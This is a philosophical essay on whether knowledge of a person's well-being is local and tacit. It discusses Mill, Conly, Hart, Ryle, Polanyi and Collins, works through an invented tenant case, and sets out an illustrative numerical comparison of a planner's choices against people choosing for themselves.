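# Whether knowledge of what makes a person's life go well is local and tacit

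## The claim and its four parts

Philosophers use the term well-being for how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Many critics of central planning and of paternalism (interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good) have argued that knowledge of well-being is local and tacit. They mean that people know things about their own good that outsiders do not, and often cannot put this knowledge into words. The thesis builds on older ideas. John Stuart Mill held in the nineteenth century that people are generally the best judges of their own good. In the twentieth, Friedrich Hayek argued that the facts an economy depends on are scattered among many people and that no one person knows them all, and Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge, which a person shows by doing or recognizing something but does not state.

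An invented case helps keep the parts of the thesis separate. Ana rents a small flat from a housing office, which offers her a larger, cheaper one across the city. She goes to see it and finds nothing wrong. Still, she feels that the move would be bad for her, and when the housing officer asks why, she cannot say. The officer has a file with her rent, her income and the floor plans of both flats, and the new flat is better on everything in the file. If Ana is right, she knows something about her own good that is not in the file.

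Someone who sides with Ana, and who thinks the office could never have found out what she knows, is making four claims:

- Variation: what is good for people differs with the person and the circumstances.
- Access: the person, or those close by, knows this better than outsiders do.
- Tacitness: those who have this knowledge cannot put much of it into words.
- Transfer: a planner cannot collect this knowledge and use it.

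A planner here is any agent that decides for many people from a distance, whether a ministry, a firm or a computer system. James C. Scott is best known as a critic of grand state schemes, but *Markets and Metis* (2024), which compares Scott with Hayek, notes that he blamed large-scale bureaucratic capitalism as well as the state for destroying local practical knowledge.

Writers often combine several of the claims. *Douglas Rasmussen on the Morality and Role of Capitalism*, a summary of a 1991 lecture by the philosopher, reports that he drew on Hayek to argue that each individual alone has the local knowledge to decide which mix of values will bring fulfilment. This argument combines variation with a very strong form of access, and the appeal to Hayek adds transfer. Each claim needs its own defence, because small changes to Ana's case make one hold while another fails.

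### Pulling the claims apart

Suppose Ana's reason is that the new flat is downwind of a brewery and she cannot bear the smell of malt. Most tenants would not mind the smell, and only Ana knows that she does, so variation and access both hold. But her taste is private without being tacit, because she can explain it in one sentence. The office could easily learn about it by adding a question about smells to its form.

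Now suppose that Ana has a lung complaint and that damp in her present flat is making it worse. Her doctor has seen the scans, while Ana has noticed nothing. The same damp does her neighbours little harm, so variation holds, but here the doctor, an outsider, knows better than Ana does. Groll discusses a starker case in *Medicine and Well-Being*. Mr Johnson, a forty-year-old man with diabetes, has gangrene in one toe and could die unless a surgeon removes it. A psychiatrist judges him competent to decide for himself. His doctor may have to respect a refusal, but Groll sees no real doubt that the operation would be best for him, and the doctor knows this.

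The doctor in that case knows that it is better to live without a toe than to die, which is hardly medical knowledge but common knowledge about what makes a life go well. The bioethicist Robert Veatch, whom Groll is answering, argues that clinical training gives doctors no special insight into their patients' good, whichever theory of well-being is true, and that they should therefore act as their patients' assistants. Groll concedes much of this. Doctors are expert in medical means, but a clinician who picked up the chart a few minutes ago is usually in a poor position to judge which ends matter to the patient. So the access claim looks sound for ends when strangers meet briefly, but weak when nearly everybody shares the good at stake and the loss would be enormous.

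Whether knowledge is tacit also does not determine whether it can be transferred. Imagine that Ana still cannot say what is wrong with the new flat, but that over ten years she has turned down four others, all on streets without shops. A clerk who noticed the pattern could predict her refusal and look for something more suitable without any explanation from her. Now imagine instead that Ana can explain everything, including that her neighbour is ill this month and relies on her, and that her shifts have just changed. The office has thirty thousand tenants and does not read her letter until the spring, when neither fact is still true, so it cannot use what she knew even though she stated all of it. Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) concerns the general problem that planning depends on knowledge that someone other than the planner has first.

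Ana's feeling may instead come only from a dread of packing. In that case she has a feeling that is hard to put into words, but no knowledge. The housing officer can't tell whether she has tacit knowledge or only such a feeling, and Ana may not be able to either. People's inability to explain their judgements therefore doesn't by itself support the tacitness claim, which needs evidence that the unexplained judgements tend to be right.

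The claims are somewhat connected. If the same things were good for everyone in all circumstances, the officer could learn what is good for Ana by considering what is good for him, and there would be little she knew better than he did. Access therefore requires some variation, though variation alone is not enough, as the example of the damp flat shows.

Who should decide is a separate question. On Groll's account, a competent patient who refuses treatment is making a decision he has a right to make, and his doctors would misunderstand him if they treated the refusal as one more piece of evidence about his good. Ana, too, could be wrong about the flat and still be entitled to turn it down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry makes the same distinction, noting that someone could hold a highly elitist view of what is good for people and still forbid all paternalistic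 interference.

### What well-being is, and who could know it

Whether Ana knows her own good better than the office does depends partly on what her good consists of. Philosophers usually sort theories of a person's good into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

Hedonism holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Ana seems to have an advantage in judging this because the pleasures and pains are hers, but someone who has watched a hundred tenants move might better predict whether moving would bring her more pleasure. She could also be wrong about her present feelings. In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), which Sophie Rietti reviewed in 2010, Daniel Haybron argues that people can be wrong about what they feel, how strongly they feel it and what causes the feeling. He targets an assumption he calls Personal Authority, which gives the first-person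 view special standing on what will make someone happy. By his analysis, it assumes that a person can fairly easily discern what is good for her (Transparency) and that people typically have the psychological equipment to choose well when they are free to choose (Aptitude). He doubts both. Haybron identifies happiness with a person's broad emotional condition rather than with pleasure, but a hedonist who wants to defend the access claim still has to answer his argument.

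On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the view suited economists because pleasure is hard to measure, while choices reveal preferences. Outsiders can therefore treat Ana's refusal as evidence of what she wants, even though she offers no reason. But people want things that are plainly bad for them, so many desire theorists have turned to the desires a person would have if she were fully informed. In one standard example, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood can stay, or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of the other two lives. His choice accurately reveals his preference but is little evidence of which life would be best for him. Ana is less sheltered, but she has never lived across the city, and neither she nor the office can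 look up what she would want if she knew both lives in full.

Objective-list theories name goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that are supposed to benefit a person for reasons other than the pleasure they give or the desires they satisfy. According to the encyclopedia, people find out what belongs on the list by reflective judgement, and the rival theories have no firmer basis. The housing officer can use reflective judgement as well as Ana can, so Ana has no special authority on what the list contains. Some philosophers prefer a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them, so it is again necessary to ask Ana.

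*How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* (Tiberius 2014) sets out a theory that lies between these positions and applies more directly to Ana's situation. On this value-fulfilment theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she succeeds by the standards of what she values over time. The values must suit her emotions, she must be able to realize them together, and she must see them as making her life go well. For Tiberius, valuing something means having a coordinated pattern of emotion and motivation toward it and treating it as relevant to how one's life is going, so a person can misjudge her own values. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* essay on Tiberius's *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018) infers that when a person's feelings conflict with her value judgements, she may learn from the feelings something about her well-being that she had not noticed. Ana may believe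 that she values space and a low rent above all, while her unease reflects how much she values something else.

Tiberius also lists four things a helper has to know: what a good life is for this person in broad terms, how to fill in the details, what changes would bring that life closer, and which of those changes the person is capable of making. She writes that no one, including the person herself, could know all of this perfectly. Closeness helps only up to a point. Parents may care about their grown children more than about anything else and still see them as the children they were. Divorced partners may know each other better than anyone else does, yet neither can advise the other because the trust has gone. Even strangers know something useful, since nearly everyone values health, friendship, comfort and security. Tiberius thinks these shared values take a helper further than people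 tend to expect, which limits the variation claim even within her theory, where each person's good depends on that person's own values.

All these theories leave open two ways in which Ana's unease could matter. It could be evidence that the move would make her life worse in some way, or it could itself be part of what makes her life worse. In *Knowing well-being*, Wiland imagines a man called Ivan who has a loving family, reaches his goals and correctly believes that these things are good for him, but senses that something is wrong and cannot say what. Wiland concludes that if Ivan thinks he is not doing well, then he is not doing well. Wiland is defending the unusual thesis that a person is fully well off only if she knows that she is, but one can accept his conclusion about Ivan without accepting that thesis. If he is right about Ivan, a life in the new flat that always felt wrong to Ana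 would be worse for that reason alone. Ana can easily communicate this part of her good by reporting that she is uneasy. But she cannot say what causes the unease, and someone would need to know the cause to tell whether the unease would last.

### Three things to know

"Knowing what is good for Ana" covers knowledge of three things: what well-being consists in, what would produce it for her, and how to do the things that produce it. Grimm (2014) makes a similar division in *Wisdom*, arguing that a wise person knows what is good or important for well-being, where she stands in relation to it, and a strategy for getting it. His example of someone who lacks the second kind of knowledge is Smith, a husband who rightly believes that a loving marriage matters but wrongly believes that he has one, while his selfishness wears it away.

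Ana and the housing officer may agree that friendship is part of a good life. Most philosophers think that a single account of well-being holds for everybody, and the variation claim is compatible with this because it requires only that different things produce well-being in different lives. But the officer does not know that Ana's friendships consist of five-minute conversations on the stairs, and that few of them would survive an hour's bus ride. Ana has the advantage in knowing what produces her well-being here, as the doctor did with the damp. She is also skilled at keeping such friendships going. She can tell when to knock, what to ask about and when to leave someone alone, but she could not write instructions for it. Grimm is inclined to think that much knowledge of how to do things does not reduce to knowledge of facts. If he is right, the tacitness claim is most plausible for this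 kind of skill.

But a planner may not need the skill of befriending Ana's neighbours. To avoid harming her, the housing office needs to know only that the move would end most of her friendships, and that fact can be stated even if Ana has not managed to state it. Anyone who argues that planners are ignorant because skills are tacit has to show that the planner's decision depends on the skill itself.

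### Whose knowledge

Under the access claim, the knowledge lies with "the person, or those close by", who may know different things. Ana's sister may remember how miserable Ana was for two years after her last move, which Ana now recalls as an adventure. Her neighbours may together know something that none of them knows alone. One has a key to Ana's flat, another looks in on her mother on Thursdays, and a third would notice if the shutters stayed closed. Ana herself may not notice how this arrangement makes the street good for her until she leaves. Knowledge of her good is a reason to let her choose if she is the one who has it, but if her family or street has it, the same reasoning favours asking them, and they may disagree with her.

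The good in question can also be a community's, which is a separate matter from what the community knows. Grimm leaves open whether the wise person is concerned with her own well-being or that of a larger group, and he quotes the naturalist Jane Goodall praising indigenous peoples who weighed major decisions by their effects seven generations ahead. Ana's neighbours might be right that her leaving would be bad for the street, where she minds several of the children after school. The officer who consults them would then learn something true and local about the street's good, but could easily record it as a fact about Ana's own good.

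## Mill on why each person is the best judge

The best-known defence of the access claim is in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill asks how far society may control an adult of ordinary understanding in matters that affect nobody else, or affect others only if they are willing. Other people may advise such a person, warn him, and even press their advice on him when he does not want it. They may not force him. Three premises in chapter IV support this:

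- Concern: a person cares more about his own well-being than anyone else does, except perhaps those strongly attached to him. Society's interest in him as an individual is slight and indirect.
- Knowledge: even the most ordinary man or woman has far better means of knowing his or her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can have.
- Presumption: when society overrules a person for his own good, it has to rely on general presumptions. These may be false, and outsiders are as likely as not to misapply the true ones.

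Mill still expects people to make mistakes. He thinks the mistakes a person makes after hearing advice do much less harm than letting others force him towards what they take to be his good.

### How well the premises hold up

Caring about something is different from knowing about it, but someone with a lot at stake will usually take more trouble to find things out and correct mistakes. The premise about concern therefore supports the access claim only indirectly. Mill makes this point about business in *The Principles of Political Economy*, where he argues that a government may have better information and may hire the best people, but this does not make up for its weaker interest in the result. The point is plausible for choosing a job or a flat, but less so where strong feeling distorts judgement, as when a frightened patient puts off seeing a doctor. Mill's exception for close attachments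 also applies to Ana's sister, who may care nearly as much as Ana does and remembers Ana's last move better.

Mill is careful to claim only that each person has better "means of knowledge" than anyone else about their own feelings and circumstances, and a person may fail to use those means. Ana had the means to notice that the damp was making her lungs worse, but she did not notice. Knowing how she feels today is also not enough to tell her whether she would be happier across the city, and an experienced housing officer might predict that better. How well people make such predictions has to be tested by experiment, and Mill offers no evidence on it.

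The premise about presumptions covers two faults. A general belief about what is good for people can be wrong on average, or it can be right on average but wrong for a particular person. Mill makes the same distinction when he discusses custom in chapter III of *On Liberty*. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it. Even if they interpreted it correctly, customs suit people of customary character in customary circumstances, and this person's character or circumstances may be different.

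Mill's claim that general presumptions are "as likely as not" to be misapplied to individuals is a guess, and it cannot be right for every good. The presumption that a man with a gangrenous toe is better off without it, for example, is almost always correct. Mill considers a version of this objection, that the law should stop each generation from repeating ways of living that have failed again and again. He answers that the public almost never restricts itself to forbidding what universal experience has condemned, and instead enforces its own tastes, as the Puritans did when they tried to put down music, dancing and the theatre. This is a good reply to a majority that has never asked what is good for the people it restrains, but a much weaker one to a health agency that has followed thousands of patients, because the agency's presumptions may be accurate.

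Mill relies on a comparison with clothes to support the variation claim. A man cannot get a coat or a pair of boots to fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and Mill thinks it no easier to fit him with a life. The comparison works well as an argument against shaping everyone on one pattern. But a tailor is an outsider who makes a coat fit by taking the customer's measurements. The comparison therefore leaves room for a planner who measures each person, though this was hardly practical when Mill wrote.

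Mill also has an argument for letting people choose how to live that would hold even if a planner knew perfectly what suited them. A person who follows custom merely because it is custom makes no choice, and so gets no practice in judging or in wanting what is good. Even if the custom suits him, he misses something Mill counts as part of living well. Mill holds that if a person has tolerable common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode".

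### Mill's own exceptions

Gerald Dworkin, reviewing Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy*, remarks that Mill never said people are the best judges of their own interests. That seems right about *On Liberty*, where Mill claims only that people care more about their own well-being, and know their own feelings and circumstances better, than others do. But in the *Principles*, he says most people take "a juster and more intelligent view of their own interest" than a law could prescribe or an official could point out. He calls this sound as a general rule and discusses the exceptions at length.

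Some of the exceptions are cases where the person lacks the knowledge. Children and the insane, for example, cannot judge for themselves. Reformers of the time wanted to add women to the list, but Mill refused. He thought women were as capable as men of managing their own affairs, and blamed the marriage laws if they seemed less so. Education is also an exception. Buyers are usually good judges of things that satisfy a want they already feel, but people who lack education tend not to feel the lack. Mill concluded that the "uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation". He therefore wanted the state to pay for elementary schools and require parents to have their children taught, while leaving families free to use other schools.

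Mill makes another exception for decisions that a person cannot take back. He presumes in favour of a person's judgement only where it comes from actual experience, especially present experience. Someone who signs a lifelong contract at an early age lacks that experience, so Mill thinks the law should be slow to enforce such contracts. His chief example is marriage. He goes much further on some private matters, and Cohen-Almagor classes his positions on marriage, having children and divorce by consent as hard paternalism.

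In other cases people know their interests but can't act on them alone. Suppose the workers in a trade would all be better off with a nine-hour day at nearly the same pay. A worker who stops after nine hours while the rest work ten will lose his job or a tenth of his wages, so none stops. A law limiting hours would then carry out the workers' judgement. Mill does not recommend such a law, but he uses the example to show that people can accept the access claim and still want legislation. He adds that the maxim has no bearing on what people do for others, such as giving to charity, and little on businesses that the owners leave to hired managers.

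Mill's discussion of poor relief is more revealing about planners. He wants the state to guarantee subsistence to the destitute, because private charity gives too much in one place and lets people starve in another. But he does not trust public officials to judge which applicants are morally deserving, because he thinks hardly any would be qualified and even those would not take the trouble to look into a person's past conduct. He concludes that the state must follow general rules and give the deserving and the undeserving the same minimum, while private givers may distinguish between them. Although his doubt is about judging people's merits rather than their good, it resembles the transfer claim in that officials would need detailed knowledge of individual lives, which Mill does not expect them to gather.

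### The competent judges of *Utilitarianism*

Mill's exceptions for education and for lifelong contracts both rest on the idea that people can judge with authority only what they have experienced. In *Utilitarianism* he uses the same idea to rank pleasures. If all or almost all of those who have experienced two pleasures decidedly prefer one, that one is more valuable. If they disagree, the majority decides. A satisfied fool may think his life better than that of a dissatisfied Socrates, but he knows only his own kind of life.

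The view that only people who have tried both lives are competent judges is awkward for *On Liberty*, because it implies that an outsider who has tried both can know better than the most ordinary man or woman who has tried one. The monk in the earlier example, who had known only the monastery, would be a poor judge of whether to leave it, but a former monk who had become a gardener might be a good one.

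Part of the conflict disappears because the two judgments are about different things. The competent judges compare kinds of pleasure in general, while the person in *On Liberty* reports on his own feelings and circumstances, about which the former monk knows little. The competent judges also have no power to force anybody, though they can recommend gardening, and *On Liberty* encourages them to do so.

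The test in *Utilitarianism* still conflicts with the variation claim. In chapter III of *On Liberty*, Mill says that the same mode of life can keep one person's faculties in their best order and crush another's inner life. Suppose a woman has tried both scholarship and farming and prefers farming, while most people with experience of both prefer scholarship. Under the test in *Utilitarianism*, the majority's preference overrides hers. But by the argument of chapter III, she may simply be a different sort of person, and the majority's preference is poor evidence about her. A reader who takes the differences between people as seriously as Mill does in *On Liberty* should treat that preference as advice about what to try.

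### Experiments in living

Experiment is central to chapter III, where Mill wants people to carry out "different experiments of living" so that practice can show what each way of life is worth. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson based an interpretation of his ethics on this phrase. Her *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991) takes Mill's own life as the model experiment. His father brought him up on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasures differ in amount but not in quality. As a young man, Mill fell into a mental crisis. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* traces the crisis to his discovery that he could not psychologically live by Bentham's view, and describes how reading Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover.

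Anderson treats Mill's crisis as evidence against Bentham's conception of the good. On her account, a conception of the good passes the test if it gives the person a self-understanding that he finds compelling and that explains both his breakdown and his recovery. Bentham's theory offered Mill no remedy, but a theory that ranked some pleasures above others and gave weight to cultivating the feelings made sense of what he had gone through.

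On the simplest reading of the access claim, Ana already knows what is good for her and a planner has to get that knowledge from her. On Anderson's reading, she may not know yet, and she finds out by living one way, noticing how it goes, and changing course. If so, her not knowing yet is no reason to take the decision away from her, and the housing office can't collect the knowledge in advance because nobody has it.

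But people don't always choose their own experiments in living. Mill's father designed his, and Mill reported how it turned out. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, describes a larger one. Owen, a manufacturer and later a socialist, housed, schooled and drilled the workers of New Lanark according to his own plan, and concluded that his principles applied to all times, persons and circumstances. Schliesser observes that Owen published neither his protocols nor his data. Still, planners can run trials too, so the case for letting participants choose the experiment has to rest on something else, such as their readiness to stop when it goes badly, or the variety that comes from many people trying different things.

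Other people can also use the results. Schliesser discusses a 2015 article by Ryan Muldoon, who reads Mill's experiments as collective attempts to discover better ways of living together, and Mill himself hoped that some uncustomary practices would prove fit to become customs. If they do, later generations can benefit without repeating every trial. Each person still has to find out whether a successful practice suits her, and a single life allows few trials and no control group. Mill, for example, could not repeat his youth without Bentham's influence to check whether Bentham was the cause.

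### Hart and Conly against Mill

An experiment teaches something only if the participant sees that it has failed. Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), thinks Mill was too hopeful in assuming that unhappy people will change their ways if they are free to. She says that people resist admitting that what they are doing makes them worse off, and that inertia keeps them doing it. She also thinks Mill misjudged the source of conformity. In her view, people want to be like one another even when nobody presses them to, so leaving them alone need not produce the variety he expected.

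The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked Mill's psychology in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963), arguing that, for various psychological reasons, individuals often do not know their own interests best. He was willing to let the law protect them from themselves. Pope quotes Hart's description of paternalism as "a perfectly coherent rationale" that abounds in civil and criminal law, and notes that Hart never worked out a careful defence of it.

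Hart had a particular difficulty because he also wanted to reject legal moralism, the view that the law may forbid conduct simply for being immoral. If the law may overrule people whenever they misjudge their own interests, a moralist can say that people who live immorally misjudge theirs, since a degraded life is bad for the person who leads it. To block this argument, Hart needs some further limit, for instance that the law may step in only when something has temporarily impaired a person's ability to decide, which would make his paternalism much narrower and closer to Mill's view.

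Conly's argument is more developed, and she avoids some of this trouble by leaving people's goals to them. *Against autonomy* (2014), a review in *Contemporary Political Theory*, describes her position as means-only paternalism. If a man is about to drink antifreeze thinking it is a sports drink, a bystander should grab his arm, because the man wants to live and has made a mistake about how to. Conly thinks that smoking, borrowing too much and saving too little are essentially the same kind of mistake. Most smokers probably wish they did not smoke, yet about a fifth of American adults still smoked when she wrote, despite years of education and high prices. She would ban cigarettes because she thinks officials who do not feel the temptation at that moment can judge more accurately than smokers whether smoking serves the smokers' own goals.

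Dworkin concedes to Conly that if Mill assumed each person is best at choosing the means to his own ends, the evidence is against that assumption. His main reply concerns the ends themselves. He argues that many of Conly's examples assume people put health first, and he lists people who do not: Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions, cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to stay fertile, and a judge who ignored medical warnings to keep working. He also objects to enforcement by punishment, because he does not think that imprudence, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, deserves it.

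Conly could answer that rare cases should not decide policy, and Dworkin agrees that they should not decide it alone. But the cases show a problem with her division between means and ends. Whether cigarettes are a bad means for someone depends on how he weighs the pleasure against the years of life he may lose, and that is a fact about his ends. As evidence that smoking is a bad trade for most smokers, Conly cites smokers' own regret. Her planner therefore still depends on what people know about their own good. The planner can use that knowledge because regret is easy to report and so many smokers share it.

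### Best judge, good judge and the right to decide

Evidence that people reason badly does not by itself refute Mill. The best judge is whoever gets the answer right more often than anyone else who might decide, and that person may still often be wrong. Ana could be a bad judge of flats and still be the best available, if the housing officer is worse. She could also be a good judge while the officer is a better one. Evidence of irrationality counts against the belief that people are good judges, but to show that they are not the best judges, a critic must compare them with a particular outsider, who is also prone to irrationality. Conly recognizes this, which is why she argues that people outside a situation estimate more accurately what will work.

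Neither belief settles who has a right to decide. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin separates two principles that Mill ran together: that interference is permitted to prevent harm to others, and that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason for compulsion. Mill attached a long list of exceptions to his generalization about who judges best, so it cannot support the word "never". Later writers sympathetic to Mill relaxed the second principle. According to Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, Dworkin came to accept restrictions that improve a person's ability to lead a rationally ordered life, and Joel Feinberg accepted restrictions on harmful conduct that is substantially nonvoluntary.

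To get closer to "never", Mill needs the idea that choosing is itself part of a good life. Dworkin prefers this reading of Mill and compares it with democracy, where ill-informed citizens keep the vote; people who are bad at prudent decisions may likewise keep the right to make them, with some exceptions. Conly regards liberty as one good among several, to be traded against the others. Measuring how accurately anyone judges what is good for a person would not settle this dispute, because it is about what well-being includes and how to respect it.

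### An invented numerical comparison

The question of accuracy is easier to see with figures. Those below are invented for illustration and come from no study. Suppose that the best share of income to save differs from person to person, with an average of 20 per cent and a variance of 100, which means a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Left to themselves, people save 6 points too little on average. This is their bias. Their individual errors also scatter around the bias with a variance of 25. Mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones, is the square of the bias plus the error variance:

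6² + 25 = 61

Now suppose that a planner makes everyone save 20 per cent, the average of people's best levels. The mean squared error of this rule is the variance of those levels, 100. People in this example are fairly poor judges, but they do better than the rule.

A planner with data about each person can do better than 100. If the data explain a share R² of the variation in best levels, the planner's error is the variation left over, 100(1 − R²). It beats self-choice when

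100(1 − R²) < 61, which means R² > 0.39

That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62 between the planner's predictions and people's true best levels. Whether real models are this accurate is an empirical question. In general, with bias b, error variance s² and variance V in people's best levels, the planner does better when R² exceeds 1 − (b² + s²)/V.

| Case | Error of self-choice | Error of one rule | R² the planner must exceed |
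|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 61 | 100 | 0.39 |
| No bias | 25 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Bias of 9 | 106 | 100 | no personal data needed |
| Best levels vary less (variance 50) | 61 | 50 | no personal data needed |
| Best levels vary more (variance 200) | 61 | 200 | 0.695 |

The single rule does better than self-choice once the bias passes about 8.7 or the variance of best levels falls below 61. Much of the disagreement between Mill and Conly is about which row of the table describes a given choice. People's needs regarding anti-freeze hardly vary. Conly thinks the bias in smoking is very large. Mill was thinking of whole ways of life, where he believed people differ enormously.

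Averages also hide how much some people lose. With a bias of 9, the single rule does slightly better on average, but a woman whose best rate is 40 per cent would miss it by 20 points under the rule and by about 9 if left to choose for herself. *A broader liberty*, a public-health argument against Mill, defends paternalism by counting lives saved across a population. That method suits harms that nearly everyone shares better than it suits her case.

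The comparison so far understates the planner's likely error, because it assumes that the planner knows the true average. A rule set 5 points away from the average has an error of 125. If an official instead sets everyone's rate at the one that is best for himself, and he is a random member of the population, his expected error is 200, because the average squared difference between two people picked at random is twice the variance. Mill complained that the public judges others in this way, consulting only its own preferences.

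An outsider who knows that people save 6 points too little can instead correct the bias and leave the choice to them. If a subsidy raised everyone's saving by 6 points, the error would fall from 61 to 25, and a planner choosing for each person would then need an R² above 0.75 to do better. Conly objects that gentle measures do not move people far enough. If the subsidy closed only 2 of the 6 points, the error would be 41, and the planner would need an R² above 0.59.

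The figures leave out any value in choosing for oneself. If being overruled is as bad for a person as 10 units of squared error, the threshold in the starting case rises from 0.39 to 0.49, though someone who follows Dworkin's reading of Mill may deny that the two can be compared this way. The figures also assume that the planner's data are about what is best for people. A planner that learned only from people's past choices would also learn the bias in them. If it predicted those choices perfectly and imposed them, its error would be 61, the same as if it had left everyone alone.

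## What makes knowledge tacit

A planner who wants to fit decisions to individuals needs data about them, and the simplest way to get it is to ask. If the tacitness claim is true, asking will miss much of what people know about their own good, because they cannot put it into words. Whether the planner could learn it another way depends on why people cannot express it.

### Knowing how and knowing that

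Most later discussion starts from a distinction that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). Knowing that is knowledge of facts, such as the fact that the bus crosses the river. Knowing how is what a person has when she can cook, argue or tell a joke well. Ryle argued against the view that knowing how consists of knowing facts, and that a person acts intelligently by considering the right truths and then applying them. In his example, a clever chess player could tell a stupid one every rule and maxim he can think of. The stupid player could learn them all by heart and still play badly, because he would not see which maxim fitted the position or how to apply it.

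Ryle also argues that his opponents' view leads to an infinite regress. Suppose that doing anything intelligently requires first considering a truth about how to do it. People can consider truths well or badly. A chess player, for example, may call to mind a useless maxim. To choose a maxim intelligently, he would first have to consider another truth about which maxims to call to mind, and before that another, so he could never make a move. Since people do act intelligently, Ryle concludes that the intelligence can lie in the action itself.

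Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* entry sets out in detail, Ana knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. They answer the regress by saying that only intentional actions draw on know-how, and that a person can think of a truth without intending to. Carl Ginet had made the related point in 1975 that a person leaving a room uses her knowledge that the knob opens the door without thinking about the knob. Some scholars think Ryle meant to deny only that people must think about what they know in order to act on it.

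The obvious objection is that an instructor can point to a swimmer and correctly tell Ana, "You could swim like that," and Ana will then know the fact but still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that she has to know it under a "practical mode of presentation", which means roughly that she must grasp the stroke as something to do as well as something to watch. Critics suspect that this brings back Ryle's knowing how under another name.

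The dispute over whether skill is an ability or knowledge of facts does not settle whether planners can collect people's skills. Those who think skill is knowledge of facts can accept that people cannot state all the facts they know. Stanley gives the example of a punch-drunk boxer who can explain his style only by acting it out and saying that this is how he fights. Ryle says that experts can only show what they know, but he also holds that someone could always in principle explain why they succeed, as Izaak Walton did for fishing and Mrs Beeton did for cookery. The housing office therefore cannot use either theory to work out which of Ana's skills it could learn about.

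Stanley and Williamson observe in *Skill* (2017) that a wine-taster knows through his skill that the wine in front of him is a Bordeaux. He can state this fact in a sentence, but he may well be unable to say how he can tell. Ana may likewise be able to state her conclusion about the flat but not her grounds, in which case the officer has to decide how far to trust her without them.

### More than we can tell

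Polanyi's best-known claim is that we can know more than we can tell. One of his main examples in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi 1962) is cycling. A cyclist can ride even if she has no idea how she keeps her balance, or has the wrong idea. Polanyi infers that she must know the separate muscular acts, since she coordinates them, but that she cannot say what they are. Recognizing faces is similar. People recognize an acquaintance at a glance, but any description they give would fit millions of others. The British police had a file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even that picture was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognized the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

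Polanyi explains these cases by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on. The cyclist attends to riding and relies on her muscles. Someone who meets a friend attends to the friend and relies on his features to recognize him. People perform badly when they shift their attention to what they were relying on, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball. If Polanyi is right, people who judge well will sometimes answer poorly when asked what they based their judgment on. Ana may rely on dozens of small things about her street when she feels that life there suits her. When the officer asks her to list them, she has to consider each one separately, and most will sound trivial.

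Polanyi accepted that tacit knowledge can be investigated. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but he points out that the cyclist could ride before anyone had made the study. He adds that these studies are always incomplete, and that a pupil still has to find the knack of combining the acts. This is a good defence of the claim that people know things they cannot tell, but it leaves open how much an observer could say about those things.

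### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins began by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. He came to think that writers on tacit knowledge, himself included, had failed to distinguish three things. He separates them in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), which he summarizes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit simply because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realize what the other person needs to hear. Collins calls the second case "mismatched saliences". Much of what the housing office does not know about Ana is like this. She has never mentioned that a neighbour looks in on her mother on Thursdays, because it did not occur to her that a housing office would care. Another tenant may want to stay near a particular clinic and prefer not to say why.

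Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Ana knows how fast she can climb her stairs without having to stop and how tired she can get without ruining the next day, but she would struggle to put a figure on either.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living in that society. Collins thinks machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Ana uses this kind of knowledge to judge when a knock on the door is welcome and how much help she can accept before she owes something in return. The answers depend on what people on her street take for granted, and may differ elsewhere in the city.

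The three usually occur together, as they probably do in mētis, Scott's term for practical skill gained in a particular setting. Collins notes that they also feel the same to the person who has them, so Ana cannot tell by introspection which of them is causing her unease.

Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) disputes the claim about somatic knowledge. It takes Collins to mean that physics fully explains cycling and that riders merely cannot calculate fast enough to use the explanation. It objects that no number of if-then rules could capture quantities that vary continuously and affect one another. That may be true, but physicists can write equations that describe such quantities, so the objection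 does not refute Collins's claim that people could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit.

### Who is unable to say it

The transfer claim depends mainly on who, if anyone, could put the knowledge into words. Some of it is merely unsaid. Ana could tell the office about Thursdays if someone asked what her neighbours do for her. Asking every tenant would be slow and expensive, but that doesn't make the knowledge tacit.

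Other knowledge can't be put into words by the person who has it, although somebody else could do so. Polanyi describes experiments in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect the shock after those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. The experimenters could have listed the right ones. Similarly, Ana could not say that she wanted to live on a street with shops, but the clerk could, having noticed that she kept turning down flats on streets without them.

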